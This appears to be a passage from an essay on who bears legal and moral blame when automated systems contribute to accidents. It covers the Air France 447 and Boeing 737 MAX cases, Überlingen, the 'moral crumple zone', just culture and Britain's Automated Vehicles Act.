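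The word "exclusively" is hard to reconcile with four criminal convictions in Switzerland, but each court considered only the parties and the law before it, so no single ruling divided responsibility for the whole accident. Starrantino and Finocchiaro, who worked at EUROCONTROL, say that in both the Swiss and Spanish judgments, the people or companies held liable had known about a weakness and failed to correct it.

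### Air France 447, from acquittal to conviction

The French case was about whether negligence by Airbus and Air France had caused the crash. Investigating judges dropped the charges in 2019, but an appeal court sent both companies to trial. In April 2023 the trial court found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. Airbus, for example, had failed to order the replacement of a type of speed probe involved in earlier incidents. But the court acquitted both companies of manslaughter because "a probable causal link isn't sufficient". The prosecutors had reached much the same view by the end of the trial. Both companies remained liable for damages.

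On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittals and fined each company €225,000, the maximum, according to a summary by Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). A separate list of the faults, Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), includes four by Airbus:

- It did not give pilots a cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure.
- It had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident.
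- It rated the failure of the probes "major" when a "hazardous" rating would have allowed regulators to act.
- It was slow to tell airlines about the danger.

Boeing gave MCAS the first rating. The court also faulted Air France for inadequate training and for doing too little with the reports its crews filed about iced probes in 2008 and 2009.

The court found that each fault had certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths. French law lets a court convict a company for ordinary negligence that indirectly causes a death, but an individual must have committed a more serious fault. The judges explicitly rejected the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused the crash.

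The two courts disagree about what the crew would have done with better preparation. The BEA's study of other flights, in which crews made similar mistakes, supports blaming the training. It gives less support for blaming the missing message, because crews who distrusted a stall warning might also disregard another message.

Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the appeal court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which assigns them more blame than a list of indirect contributions would suggest. SNPL, the main French airline pilots' union, welcomed the judgment and said it had always been unacceptable to put responsibility on the pilots alone. The president of the victims' association said the judgment had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009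 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

The convictions are not final. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews points of law and could order another trial. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the judgment contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. In September 2026 a Paris court convicted another company, the Spanish airline Swiftair, over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people, and fined it €225,000 (France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026)).

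### The 737 MAX and the missing conviction

American prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud but never with causing the deaths. In January 2021 the Department of Justice accused the company of conspiring to deceive the FAA officials who decided what training MAX pilots needed. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the agreement.

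Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only person to stand trial. He was charged with misleading the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him the system had been expanded and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Later that year Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle a regulator's claim that he had misled investors, without admitting or denying it, and Boeing paid $200 million.

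In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected that deal. The department then offered to let Boeing avoid a conviction in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. In November 2025 the same judge dismissed the case, though he wrote that he did not believe dismissal served the public interest. Some of the families asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

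In the civil courts, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for the Ethiopian Airlines crash and admitted that it had built an aircraft with an unsafe condition. It settled most of the claims, and in November 2025 the first jury to decide one awarded a victim's family more than $28 million.

Boeing has paid thousands of times more than Airbus or Air France paid in fines, but it has not been convicted over the crashes. Each French fine equalled a few minutes of the company's revenue. Families in both countries kept fighting for years after the companies offered money, which suggests many of them wanted a finding of guilt as much as compensation.

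### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 is one of Elish's main examples. Automation had left the pilots with less practice and a confusing cockpit, yet much of the early discussion was about their mistakes.

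The Swiss court convicted managers, the appeal court in Paris convicted companies, and Boeing admitted building an unsafe aircraft. These outcomes seem to count against Elish's argument, but Contissa and colleagues consider the Swiss case unusual because courts had mostly concentrated on the last human in the chain.

But no court had to decide whether to punish the pilots in all three cases or the controller at Zurich, because they had died. The near miss over Japan in 2001 is a better test, because the controllers survived. Prosecutors charged the trainee who had used the wrong flight number and the controller supervising him. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2006, but a higher court convicted both in 2008 and gave them suspended prison sentences, which Japan's Supreme Court upheld in 2010. The trainee had made a mistake, so this is only partly a case of blame without control. Still, nobody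 died, and the 747's captain had manoeuvred against his TCAS advisory because the rules then let him choose whether to follow it.

Forkner's trial suggests a variation on Elish's idea, in which an organisation can have its own crumple zone. Forkner was not in the cockpit when MCAS acted, but he was the person most closely involved with the paperwork. The person who takes the blame in such cases is usually senior enough to sign a document but not to choose the design.

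### Tracking and tracing

Elish's concept describes where blame tends to go. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for people to have enough control to deserve blame. The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

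The original MCAS failed the tracking condition when its sensor was faulty, because it responded neither to the aircraft's real angle of attack nor to the crew's obvious reason for pulling up. At Überlingen, TCAS and the controller each responded to the right reason, but the combined system did not, and a regulator who checks each component separately would miss that failure.

Tracing is harder to satisfy. The captain of Ethiopian 302 knew he was responsible for the flight but knew little about how MCAS worked. Boeing's engineers knew the software but misjudged how pilots would react to it. Possibly nobody had all the necessary knowledge.

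The Skyguide managers come much closer to meeting the condition. They knew that controllers worked alone at night, they had the power to stop it, and safe staffing was plainly their job. Air France 447 falls in between because Airbus and Air France both had reports about the probes, but the French courts attributed that knowledge to the companies, not to a named engineer or manager.

### Whether shared responsibility is enough

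Several people can share responsibility for an accident without any one of them having controlled everything, and one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others took part. The Bülach judge relied on this idea when he refused to let the managers shift the blame to others. It is also a reply to some philosophers, who conclude from cases like MCAS that automation can create a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is properly responsible. In the MCAS case, a test pilot who knew about slow reactions could answer for how he reported them, and an engineer could answer for relying on one sensor.

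Treating responsibility as shared fits most of the accidents here, because investigators found many people who could have acted differently. It works less well before an accident, when people who share responsibility for a sector may each wait for another to act. It can also leave families with several organisations that each accept a small part of the blame and no one who will explain the whole accident.

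The law partly solves the problem of payment by separating it from blame. Contissa and colleagues explain that an airline can owe passengers compensation without being at fault, and can then try to recover the money from a manufacturer or an air traffic company. Victims don't have to wait for someone to work out the causes, but the payment doesn't establish who should have decided differently.

### Just culture

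People who expect punishment for mistakes have a good reason to hide them. Aviation tries to reduce that incentive through "just culture". Under EU Regulation 376/2014, staff must report certain safety events within 72 hours, and their employers generally may not punish them for reported honest mistakes. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

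ICAO's rules likewise make prevention the sole purpose of accident investigations, and they restrict the use of cockpit recordings in court unless a national authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. A prosecutor can still investigate separately, and the EU's reporting rules don't override national criminal law. The Japanese controllers' convictions alarmed controllers elsewhere for this reason, and a trainee who confuses two flight numbers may now think about calling a lawyer before reporting the mistake.

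Protecting people who report a danger can make their managers more accountable, because the managers can no longer claim that they didn't know about it. Air France's pilots had reported the iced probes, and the French court blamed the company for doing too little about those reports. The judgment partly answers the objection families can reasonably make, that a system designed for learning from mistakes may let people escape the consequences.

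The same bargain would have to cover logs of automated advice. If managers disciplined controllers for accepting proposals within four seconds, controllers would learn to open the details, wait and click. The log would look better, but the controllers would not be checking more carefully. A centre would do better to use individual entries for investigations and only grouped figures for routine management, except where an entry suggests deliberate misconduct.

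### Britain names a company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. This applies to cars that the government has authorised to drive themselves without anyone monitoring them, and the Act calls the person a "user-in-charge". A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is accountable to regulators for how the car drives. It must also nominate an individual responsible for the safety information it gives regulators, and hiding or falsifying that information can be a crime. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

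The user keeps other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. The user must also take over when the car signals a handover, but the warning must give the user enough time to prepare, and the immunity lasts through that period. A handover one second before impact, like those in the Tesla crashes, would not make the user responsible for the collision.

An airline captain has no such immunity while the autopilot is flying, because captains have to keep watching and the British user doesn't. This difference is fair as long as captains can monitor the autopilot and intervene, which is what their training and the disconnect button are for. Denying immunity to a controller would be unfair if her centre let software handle 15 flights that she wasn't following. If the centre doesn't expect her to supervise those flights, the British approach of naming a company in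 advance suits them better. The FAA's proposed drone rules move in that direction, though they put the duty on the operator, while the British Act puts it on the company behind the driving system.

The Act protects only people who do not have to monitor the car. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The Act would not protect a British test driver who had a duty to monitor the car. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe a system as needing supervision even when few people could supervise it well. Regulators will have to judge that claim before they authorise the car.

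The Act also borrows from aviation by creating inspectors who investigate crashes to prevent future ones, without assigning blame. They will depend on what the cars record, including when a car alerted its user to take over and how long the user had to respond.
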